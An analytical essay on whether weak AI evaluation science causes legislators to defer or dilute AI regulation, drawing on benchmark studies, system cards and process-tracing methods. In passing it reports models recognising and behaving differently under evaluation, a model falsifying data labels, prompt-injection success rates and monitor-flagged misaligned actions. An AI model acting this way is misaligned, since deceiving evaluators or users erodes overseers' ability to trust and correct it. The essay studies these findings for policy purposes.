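# Does Weak AI Evaluation Science Lead Legislators to Delay Regulation?

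## What AI laws need to measure and what can be measured now

Since 2021, the European Union, several American states and other governments have drafted laws on how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Lawmakers who postpone or soften these laws often say that nobody can yet test AI systems well enough to enforce them. Poor testing may be the true cause of the delay, or it may be an excuse for a choice that lawmakers made on other grounds, such as cost or foreign competition. It may also change the kind of law they write without affecting the timing. The difference matters because funding better tests will bring rules forward only if poor tests are delaying them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence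 dilemma" in which early rules may be useless or harmful, but waiting may leave people exposed.

### The terms, and who does the work

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and some also let outside testers evaluate them, such as Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. A *benchmark* is an evaluation that uses the same tasks and scoring rule for every model, so that anyone can compare the scores. University and company researchers write most benchmarks to track research progress, and regulators later use them for other purposes.

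An *audit* is an outside check of a developer or a system against stated criteria. A private firm, a non-profit group or a public authority can carry it out, and it may cover a company's records and management as well as its model. A *standard* is a written specification of how to do something and, often, what result is good enough. Expert committees at recognised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write standards. An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI and develops testing methods, usually without the power to regulate. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, has tested models from two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

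All of these depend on *evaluation science*, the methods for determining whether a test measures what its makers say it does, how large its errors are, and what its results imply outside the test.

### Five points at which a law may need a measurement

A law on dangerous AI models first needs a way to identify them. The direct way would be to test every model for danger. Several legislatures have instead used a compute threshold, which applies the law to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. This measure is rougher, but that can be tolerable here because a mistake may mean no more than some paperwork for the developer of a harmless model.

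Stating the duty can require more measurement, depending on the kind of duty. An outcome duty requires a developer to achieve a result, such as keeping a risk below a set level, and it means little until someone can estimate that risk. A process duty requires the developer to do something checkable, such as publishing a test plan or reporting incidents. An official can verify that a company has published a plan without knowing how dangerous its model is.

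The developer then has to prove compliance. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) says regulators rely on benchmark results to judge compliance, assign risk categories and permit deployment. It warns that a system could win approval on a worn-out test even though its score doesn't reflect its real abilities and risks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) found that several key provisions of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, include benchmarks.

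Enforcement requires more reliable evidence. An authority that fines a company must expect the company's experts to rerun the test, so two competent laboratories need to get roughly the same result. Revising the rule requires comparable results over several years, so that legislators can see whether risks have changed and whether a threshold is still set at the right level. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

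The objection that "AI cannot be measured" is therefore incomplete unless the person making it specifies which of these uses they mean, because a test too crude to justify a fine may still be good enough to decide who must file a report.

### Why evaluation science is immature

Many tests have doubtful validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing under test. About 78% of the papers defined what they tested, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a regulator cannot tell whether a model two points above a pass mark is better than one two points below it. The review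 covers public research benchmarks up to 2024, which lawmakers could most easily adopt, but it provides little evidence about the private tests that developers and institutes run today.

Results also shift with how testers prompt and equip a model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models use far more tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average, though they used only 12 problems and the spread was almost as large as the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, a larger budget and repeated attempts added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a medical test, and SWE-Bench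 Pro, a programming test, extra tokens added only about 0.3 points, so no single correction factor would fix all the scores. The newer models also did best at the large budgets, so tests with small budgets may understate the strongest models by the most.

A model's ranking can also depend on its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and manages its steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks agreed across scaffolds. On a scale where higher means closer agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The phrasing of a prompt can affect results as well. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a British test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in which results differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and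 prompts phrased otherwise.

As models improve, tests become less able to tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) took the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 benchmarks, divided it by its estimated standard error, and converted the resulting ratio R into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading models become impossible to tell apart. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was 0.7 or more, meaning the gap was smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks did so. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that its new model of that name had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score on a valid test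 of a dangerous skill still shows that the model has the skill, but the test can no longer show how much further the next model goes, which a legislator revising a threshold would want to know.

Models also recognise tests, and may behave better in them than elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a research problem because it erodes trust in some assessments. OpenAI's safety report on its Astra model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), says Apollo Research found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Models can also recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports British results for two Anthropic models. When testers asked afterwards, the newer Claude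 Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned this unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. It remains unsettled how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The same paper cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another, on models with public weights, in which it changed their answers slightly at most.

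Finally, there is no agreed way to estimate from a score how much real harm a model will cause. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". In one of their examples, language models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Developers rely on judgement instead. In the safety report on its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity testing. The change may well have been sensible, but an outside official would find it hard to check because the estimates are adjectives.

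### The science gap, the standards gap and the capacity gap

A legislator who calls AI untestable may have any of three shortages in mind, and they have different remedies.

A *science gap* exists where there is no valid test for the property that a law cares about. One such property is whether a model would deceive its developers if it thought nobody was checking. Apollo Research tested Astra for this kind of misbehaviour and mostly saw low rates, but concluded that the results were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, partly because Astra recognised so many of the tests. The gap may be wide. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the concerns of the EU AI Act, and describes a law that demands broad risk assessment and a technical field that focuses mainly on performance. Only research can close a science gap, and nobody can reliably say how long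 that will take.

A *standards gap* exists when no recognised body has agreed which test and pass mark count, even though tests may exist. For example, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro have allowed from 473,000 to 16 million tokens per attempt. A developer and a regulator could both run that test competently with different token budgets and disagree about whether a model had passed. A committee can settle this by choosing a budget, even before scientists know which one is best. The late European standards for high-risk AI systems are the best-known example of a standards gap in legislation.

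A *capacity gap* exists when there are too few qualified testers, auditors or authorities to apply tests and standards, even if those tests and standards exist. Money, training and time can close it. Suppose a law required a month of expert examination for each new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), but only a handful of teams in the country could do the work. Developers would have to wait for an examination, or the examinations would have to be cut back.

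One case can involve more than one gap. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. A larger team with more time would have produced more data, but Astra would still have recognised the tests.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is just under 1%. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound.

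| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that could still occur in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number may be far lower than the bound, or zero. But small tests can miss real failures. In one simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.17%. A tester who stopped at 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsified labels. When Apollo changed the prompt to explain the harm false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. Which rate applies to ordinary use depends on how users write their prompts, and testers cannot learn that from more laboratory runs.

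Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of serious harm, and a developer brings the regulator its 300 clean trials. The regulator still needs to know what counted as a failure, since 10,000 clumsy answers are much less serious than 10,000 usable instructions for an attack. It also needs to estimate how many people will use the model and for what, and to know how closely the trials resembled that use. That is hard to judge because an attacker can keep trying until something works. In a test that hid malicious instructions in material Astra was reading, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%. Filters and monitoring around the released model might lower the danger, but they need to be tested too.

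Even a perfect forecast of harm would not settle whether a risk is "unreasonable". Someone has to weigh the harm against the model's benefits, the burden of further precautions, and what a wrongdoer could already do without the model. Someone must also decide whether, when doubt remains, a developer may release a model until the regulator shows it is dangerous or must hold it back until the developer shows it is safe. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established mechanism for validating the level of risk that developers accept before a release. That gap is partly scientific, but the choice of a tolerable level would remain political even with better tests. The law also does not always require a number, since courts in negligence cases have long judged reasonableness by comparing what people did with what a careful person would have done.

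### Can regulators validate AI as they validate cars and drugs?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that AI evaluation has a more fundamental problem than immature methods. They say a safety test works when a causal theory connects it to untested cases. Because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h. Drug trial designers expect from pharmacology that body weight affects the right dose, so they include patients of different weights and apply the results to similar patients later.

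Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, has no such theory. A model adjusts billions of internal numbers to fit patterns in its training data, and researchers cannot say which features of an input will decide the output. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In their small example benchmark, the dangerous requests all contain the word "help". A toy that had learned only to refuse requests containing that word could pass the benchmark and still explain bomb-making to a child who asked without using it. They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. Researchers cannot currently rely on mathematical proof instead, because verifying even a trivial property of a large model for every possible input is computationally intractable.

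They also answer the objection that drugs and cars are uncertain too. They reply that failures there lead scientists to correct a theory, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. Another objection is that evaluators could use larger benchmarks that imitate real use. They reply that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will fit it to quirks of the test, even when the questions are hidden.

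The best reply is that random sampling, like a causal theory, can justify predictions from a test. A pollster can estimate an election result without knowing why people vote as they do, and a drug trial can show that a treatment works before anyone understands the mechanism, because researchers assign the treatment at random. The pollster needs a fair sample of the relevant population, which for an AI model is its real use. The imaginary toy passes its test because somebody wrote the questions by hand. A fresh random sample of the questions children ask would probably reveal its faults, and developers cannot tune a model to questions that nobody has drawn yet.

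OpenAI has done something close to this. Before releasing Astra, it took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming tool, and had the new model produce the final step of each. An automated monitor flagged 34 results (0.063%) as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 (0.135%) for the previous model. If we treat the tasks as independent and count only sampling error, Astra's rate is between roughly 0.04% and 0.09%. This estimate is usable even though the model's inner workings remain largely opaque.

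OpenAI's own figures show some of the reply's limits. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so the replay was not a perfect copy of real work. The company treats the result as a signal about use by its own staff, because outside customers use the model differently. Attackers also behave differently from a random sample of users. And a disaster that would occur once in ten million uses would almost certainly not appear in a sample of 54,000.

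Stanovsky and colleagues are therefore right that tests cannot guarantee safety or rule out rare or deliberately provoked catastrophes, but they go too far in claiming that no test, however large, can indicate how a model will behave. They also propose regulating AI now according to its use, with two measures that do not depend on a validated safety test. These are mandatory human oversight wherever a malfunction would be grave, whatever the model's scores, and warning labels where society can accept the risk.

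## How to tell whether weak measurement caused a delay

AI tests have serious faults, but this does not prove that those faults have delayed any law. Some people who distrust the tests, such as Stanovsky and colleagues, still want rules now. A legislator who thinks the tests are excellent may also vote for a delay because an election is near. Explaining a delay requires evidence about that particular decision, and it helps to define "delay" first.

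### Deferral, dilution and delegation

*Deferral* means not passing a rule, or postponing its start date. *Dilution* means passing or keeping a rule after removing a duty, making it voluntary, or narrowing its reach. A legislature can do both at once, for example by exempting small firms and giving everyone else another year.

*Delegation* means imposing a duty and leaving the details to an agency or a standards body. A law might require developers to test for cybersecurity risks and let an agency choose the tests. The statute will look vague, but the duty still binds. A good check is what developers must do if the agency never acts. If they must still make a reasonable attempt to comply, the legislature has delegated. If they don't have to do anything until the agency publishes its tests, the legislature has in effect deferred the duty for as long as the agency takes.

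Radaelli and Rangoni (2025), in *Regulation and its Metrics*, compare several ways to measure how strong a rule is. One of them, from the study of international law, separately scores how binding the rule is (obligation), how exactly it states what to do (precision), and how much authority it gives to others (delegation). A statute that delegates may be less precise but just as binding, whereas making a duty voluntary removes the obligation. In their example, obligation increased between 2004, when credit rating agencies had only a non-binding international code, and 2009, when the European Union imposed compulsory licensing and sanctions. They also warn against measuring regulation by page count, since one page can hold a strict prohibition. Similarly, an AI bill can get weaker as it grows longer in committee.

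A legislature may also consider a rule and decide against it, which closes the question, whereas deferring leaves it open, often with a review date or a condition for returning to it. *Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and ’t Hart, 2019) defines policy inaction as not intervening in an issue at least potentially within policymakers' jurisdiction when plausible interventions existed. It describes five types. Inaction is calculated when policymakers choose to wait, perhaps for more evidence, and ideological when it follows from their convictions about the role of the state. It is imposed when powerful actors block a measure, reluctant when policymakers lack money or workable tools, and inadvertent when they never notice the issue. Weak measurement could explain calculated or reluctant inaction, but not the vote of someone who thinks government should leave AI to the market, because better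 tests would not change that person's mind.

A law with a late start date counts as deferred only if an earlier version started sooner, or if the legislature postponed the date after passing the law, as happened with the European Union's high-risk rules. A late date that was in the bill from the beginning does not count, since companies need time to prepare. The audit clauses in bills from California, New York and Illinois also have to be compared with earlier versions of the same clauses.

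When a legislature makes a mandatory precaution voluntary, it dilutes the rule, even if it keeps every word describing the precaution. Most companies may keep taking the precaution, but a company that stops will face no penalty.

A law that orders a study may or may not delay regulation, depending on what the study replaced. If a bill required outside audits and the final act only orders a report on audits, the legislature has diluted the bill. It has also deferred the audits if the act provides for a decision after the report; otherwise it has dropped them. If the audits go ahead while officials study how to improve them, the legislature has neither deferred nor diluted the requirement. If nobody had proposed a duty, the study may be ordinary preparation.

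### Three claims about the cause

Weak measurement can be linked to a delay in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence in the record. People who say that poor tests delayed a law may mean that weak measurement was the *decisive cause*, so that the rule would have arrived on time with good tests and everything else unchanged. They may mean that it was a *contributing cause*, which made the delay more likely or longer in combination with other pressures. Or their evidence may show only that it was a *stated reason*, which lawmakers gave for a decision they had made on other grounds.

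| | Decisive cause | Contributing cause | Stated reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The objection precedes the decision, and the new date follows the timetable for the missing tests or standards | The objection comes early, but the delay follows only when another pressure builds | The objection comes late, or the new date follows an election or a trade negotiation |
| Who raises it | Regulators, testers and supporters of the rule, as well as opponents | Opponents and some supporters, alongside other complaints | Mainly people who gain from delay and had already opposed the rule on other grounds |
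| Once better tests or standards arrive | Opponents drop the objection and the rule goes ahead | Some opponents drop out, and others hold on | Opponents find a new objection or demand still better tests |

The timing also depends on which gap lawmakers have in mind. A fixed delay makes sense for a standards gap or a capacity gap, because committees and training programmes can keep to a schedule. But a legislature that cites the state of the science to postpone a rule on deceptive models by exactly one year probably chose that length for some other reason.

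When lawmakers dilute a rule, the duties they cut are evidence of their reasons. If poor tests were the problem, we would expect lawmakers to cut outcome duties and keep process duties, such as incident reporting. If they cut incident reporting as well, poor tests cannot be the whole explanation.

Sometimes no single cause is decisive. Suppose the legislature would shelve a bill because of poor tests, but the governor would veto it anyway because of its cost. It seems fairest to call each a contributing cause, even though funding better tests alone would not save the bill.

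### The rival causes

Besides weak measurement, the obvious possible causes of a delay are industry lobbying, fear of losing a technology race, conflict between levels of government, the cost of compliance, and elections. If an election caused the delay, the vote or the start date should move to after the election, perhaps with no change to the text. A conflict between levels of government should appear as an argument over who may regulate, which perfect tests would not settle. Fear of falling behind China is a reason to oppose every duty, including the duty to publish a safety plan, which requires no test. Compliance cost is harder to separate from weak measurement, because a company that doesn't know which test an official will accept may have to pay for several.

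Lobbying is the hardest explanation to separate from the others, since lobbyists can use any of the other arguments. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. Experts mentioned agenda-setting (shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider) in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. They described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so these are outsiders' views. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, in the sense of making it serve private interests at the public's expense.

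Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for such influence in news coverage in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they read 100 news stories about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025, and counted 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture. The dominant narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, neither of which is a complaint about poor tests. Industry may make that complaint in private or in technical committees, but its public case doesn't seem to depend on it.

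Rival causes also need not exclude one another, as Collier acknowledges in a 2019 note to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011). A lobbyist may win a delay by persuading legislators that the tests are too poor, so that lobbying and weak measurement are both part of the same process. Companies may even contribute to the weak measurement. In nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts described companies managing information to their advantage, usually by withholding details of their systems, and outside testers need such details. One interviewee suspected that some companies might be deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies. If that suspicion is right, a late standard is partly a result of lobbying, and a government that only gave the standards body more time would be rewarding the obstruction.

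### Testing a cause inside one case

Statistics offer little help here because there are few AI laws, and they differ in too many ways to compare a large group that had good tests with one that did not. Political scientists in this position use *process tracing*, which Bennett and Checkel (2015), in *Process Tracing*, define as using evidence from within a case to infer what caused its outcome. The investigator works out what each explanation implies about the sequence of events, then looks for evidence of it in drafts, minutes, votes and interviews. Bennett and Checkel advise being equally tough on every explanation, because people tend to notice evidence for the one they already favour.

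Evidence varies in strength. A *hoop test* looks for something that should be there if the explanation is true. Failing makes the explanation much less likely, but passing supports it only slightly, because false explanations often pass too. A *smoking-gun test* looks for something that would be surprising if the explanation were false. Passing raises confidence a great deal, and failing lowers it less, since even a true cause may leave no such trace. Collier adds two more tests: a *straw in the wind*, which shifts belief only slightly either way, and a *doubly decisive* test, rare in politics, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

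Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact. Call the hypothesis H and the evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E if H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E if H) + P(not H) × P(E if not H)]

This example uses invented numbers. An investigator starts out 50% confident that weak measurement was a real cause of some delay, whether decisive or contributing, rather than only a stated reason. The first piece of evidence is that a leading legislator cited poor tests when voting for the delay. The probability of this is high, say 0.9, if weak measurement was a real cause. But it is also fairly high, say 0.7, if the legislator had other motives, because poor tests make a respectable excuse. The investigator's confidence therefore rises only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56%.

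The second piece of evidence is that opponents drop their objection once a recognised body publishes standards. Suppose the probability of this is 0.6 if weak measurement was a real cause, since some opponents will have other complaints too, and 0.15 if it was only an excuse, since opponents would usually find another. Starting again from 50%, the probability that weak measurement was a real cause becomes 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.075), or 80%.

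| Evidence | Probability if a real cause | Probability if only a stated reason | Belief if it appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legislator cites poor tests | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
| Opponents drop the objection once standards exist | 0.6 | 0.15 | 80% | 32% |

The statement is weaker evidence than the change of position, even though weak measurement was more likely to produce the statement if it did cause the delay. The strength of each piece of evidence depends on how many times more likely it is if weak measurement caused the delay than if it didn't, which is about 1.3 for the statement and 4 for the change of position. If both appear, and neither makes the other more likely except through the cause itself, belief that weak measurement caused the delay rises to about 84%. Ten independent statements by ten legislators would push that belief above 92%, but ten statements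 read from the same briefing note count as one.

The figures of 0.9 and 0.7 come from a worked example by Bennett about whether a moral taboo has kept American leaders from using nuclear weapons. If it has, somebody should have raised moral objections in their meetings, but leaders whose real motive was fear of retaliation might have raised them too. Bennett admits that such numbers are usually subjective. People who start far apart will converge if strong evidence keeps arriving. For example, if one observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a coin has two heads and another thinks there is a 50% chance, ten heads in a row will move them to 91% and 99.9%. A single law provides much less evidence than that, and an investigator who started at 20% would reach only 50% after seeing opponents drop their objection. A conclusion about one law should therefore hold up under some changes to the starting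 point before anyone relies on it.

The stronger evidence is how opponents react once the standards exist, so it comes later. Until then, the investigator has to rely on what people said and did at the time of the decision.

### Which statements deserve more weight

A public statement that tests are poor is weak evidence that they caused a delay, because so many people have reason to make it. In his chapter on ideas in Bennett and Checkel's book, Alan Jacobs says that politicians have strong incentives to stress good-policy reasons and hide self-interested ones, even in later memoirs. Officials may also mention an argument that changed nothing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Love's analysis of 854 American federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may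 cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

People are more believable when they speak against their own interest. A sponsor of an AI bill who reluctantly admits that its tests do not work is therefore more credible than an opponent who gladly says the same. Private remarks are usually better evidence than public ones. Wei and colleagues report, for example, that many companies that back AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. But people also bargain and posture in private, and they may keep or release only the records that flatter them.

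If the records of a debate are good, the absence of a topic from them can be informative. Jacobs studied the officials who designed Germany's public pension scheme of 1889. They thought of it as insurance, and fairly complete records of their closed meetings show no discussion of whether later governments might raid the fund, though some of those present would have gained by raising the point. Within thirty years, political misappropriation had wiped out the fund. Similarly, if full minutes of an AI committee showed months of talk about costs and none about tests, there would be little reason to believe a later press release that blamed the tests for a delay. If the minutes are missing or secret, the lack of any recorded discussion is much weaker evidence.

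A legislator's statements on other subjects are also useful evidence. A legislator might oppose AI audits on the grounds that benchmark scores are unreliable, then quote benchmark scores to support buying AI for public hospitals. That legislator may have reasons for treating the two cases differently, but a general distrust of benchmarks isn't one of them.

### Demands for certainty as a lobbying tactic

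Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008) argue in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* that calls for scientific proof can be an effective political and economic tactic. Most scientific findings are probabilistic, so opponents who can stop an agency from acting until it has an unambiguous justification can defeat or postpone most rules, often for decades, while a profitable and possibly dangerous activity continues. Their exploratory review of controversies that other researchers had already documented is good evidence that the tactic exists, but it doesn't show how often demands for better evidence are tactical.

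Freudenburg's *SCAMming environmental policy* also shows how officials can use the same kind of doubt to justify opposite policies. On 21 December 2004, an American task force "could not be sure" that prescription drugs imported from Canada would be safe, and recommended keeping the imports illegal. The next day, the US Forest Service decided that it could not be sure logging would harm the environment, and dropped a requirement for environmental impact statements in its forest plans. Uncertainty alone cannot explain either decision, so something else must have determined which side had to prove its case.

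The tobacco industry left unusually direct evidence of intent. Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty* quotes an executive who wrote, "Doubt is our product." Such a document is a smoking gun in the technical sense, because a company with honest doubts would be very unlikely to write it.

The evidence on AI is less direct. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. The researchers say businesses' sparser citations conflict with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", and they describe those calls as a potential delay tactic.

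The finding counts only mildly against the idea that companies want more evidence for its own sake. A company may know a lot about its own systems without citing anything, and it may leave legal and official sources to its trade association, since trade associations cited more of both in their comments. The study also didn't test whether the businesses that cited little were the ones asking for delay. Tran and colleagues note that a rule can match one group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator.

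Companies can also gain from weak measurement by supplying the measure themselves, without asking for a delay. In interviews by Wei and colleagues, a former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details because they have more data, and compared arguing with them to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Another expert complained that companies present demographic diversity in AI-generated text and images as the great goal of AI ethics, when it covers only a tiny part of the problem. A legislature that accepted such a measure could regulate the wrong thing even if it passed its law on time.

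Supporters of regulation have interests too. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that established companies can use rules to raise their rivals' costs, and that campaign groups can persuade lawmakers to favour controls by defining the problem for them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hurried lawmakers who lack expertise will seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the rules. Having an interest is not enough to discredit an argument, because almost everyone in the debate over AI law has one.

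A company that says current tests cannot support a fine probably wants to avoid fines, but it may also be right. The benchmark review by Bean and colleagues is equally sound when a lobbyist quotes it. Many of the researchers who most want AI tests to succeed say openly that the tests are poor, whereas tobacco companies disputed a danger that the evidence supported. Wei and colleagues also stress that industry experts often have real expertise. The former staffer recalled that witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, who had once fought cybercrime in government, mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

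Weak measurement can cause a delay even when the people who complain about it are insincere. A lobbyist who cares only about costs may persuade a legislator who is sincerely worried about bad tests. Weak measurement is then a real reason for that legislator to delay, and with better tests the lobbyist would have lost this argument. An investigator therefore needs to find out what persuaded the people whose votes decided the matter, who may not be the people who first raised the objection. Whether poor tests justify waiting is a separate question, and the answer does not depend on who makes the argument.

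## The argument for waiting until the tests improve

A lawmaker with no stake in the AI industry could still make a respectable case for waiting. It has four premises:

- Officials cannot apply a rule fairly without a test that tells them who has broken it.
- Better tests will arrive soon.
- Waiting for them costs little.
- Early rules are hard to undo.

If all four hold, a legislature should put off its rule until the tests are ready. The difficulty of undoing rules matters because a legislature that could easily correct its mistakes would have little reason to wait. It could pass a rough rule now and replace it once the tests improved.

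### Does a fair rule need a test?

Under a fair rule, companies can find out what the law demands, and officials treat similar cases alike. This is hard when competent laboratories disagree about whether a model passes. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, add that a government gets only the appearance of oversight if it orders audits and disclosures without paying for people who can evaluate them. Their example is the environmental impact statement that American law requires for some projects. A typical statement may cost $250,000 to $2 million, yet government auditors found little information on whether the statements are worth their cost.

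In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) had already answered similar complaints by Frazier and others about bills in New York and California. Critics said that words such as "unreasonable" were unclear, that enforcers lacked resources and that there might be too few auditors. Salib replies that these objections would defeat any law, since every statute has some vague terms and every regulator is short of money. A broad standard even has an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because it leaves companies free to look for them.

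The premise is sound for an outcome duty backed by a heavy fine, but not for process duties such as incident reporting. The argument therefore supports, at most, postponing particular clauses of a law.

### Are better tests coming?

A legislature can plan for when a standards gap or a capacity gap will close, but it cannot do so for a science gap. Researchers keep improving their tests, but benchmarks become less useful over time and some newer models are better at recognising tests. Waiting would therefore help only if tests improved faster than models.

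Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025) doubt that waiting alone will produce the missing evidence, because companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. Researchers also learn most about what is easiest to study. They can readily train a language model to stop voicing open prejudice, but subtler biases remain in how it describes different groups of people.

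A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the flight that destroyed it in 1986. If every launch carried the same risk, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after nine successes was still about 28%.

Governments should pay for evaluation research in the meantime, as supporters of waiting can argue, but a research grant does not give researchers access to a company's private records. If better tests depend on information that developers will release only when the law requires it, delaying that requirement will also delay the tests.

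### What the option to wait is worth

*Option value* is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a decision open. A house buyer who can read a surveyor's report before paying is better off than one who must pay today, as long as the house is still for sale by then. A legislature gains in the same way by waiting if it will know more later and can still act then.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how option value can overturn an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. In one example, a policy against a pollutant costs an unrecoverable $2 billion and prevents expected damage worth $2.5 billion, so the ordinary calculation gives a net gain of $0.5 billion. But suppose that in ten years society will learn whether each ton of the pollutant does half as much damage as now or one and a half times as much, with equal probability. If the damage is low, the policy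 is not worth its cost. Waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage is high is worth about $87 million more than adopting it at once.

That result depends on how quickly the pollutant disappears. When Pindyck halves the rate from 2% to 1% a year, immediate adoption becomes the better choice by $162 million. Money spent on compliance can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but lasting damage is a reason to act. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a climate example in which waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point.

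### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A danger is real with probability p = 0.2, and if it is real it will do harm of H = 100. A rule costing C = 10 would prevent it. Acting now is worth

pH − C = 20 − 10 = 10

Waiting loses a share d = 0.3 of the benefit, because some of the harm happens before the rule starts. In exchange, the legislature gets a test and passes the rule only if the test gives a warning. The test has a sensitivity s, the probability that it gives a warning when the danger is real, and a false-alarm rate f, the probability that it gives one when there is no danger. Waiting is worth

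ps((1 − d)H − C) − (1 − p)fC

The first part is the gain from catching a real danger late, and the second is the cost of rules that the legislature passes because of false alarms. With these figures the formula reduces to 12s − 8f. The table also shows the results if the rule costs 30 instead of 10.

| What the legislature does | Value if the rule costs 10 | Value if the rule costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
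| Acts now | 10 | −10 |
| Waits for a perfect test (s = 1, f = 0) | 12 | 8 |
| Waits for a good test (s = 0.9, f = 0.1) | 10 | 4.8 |
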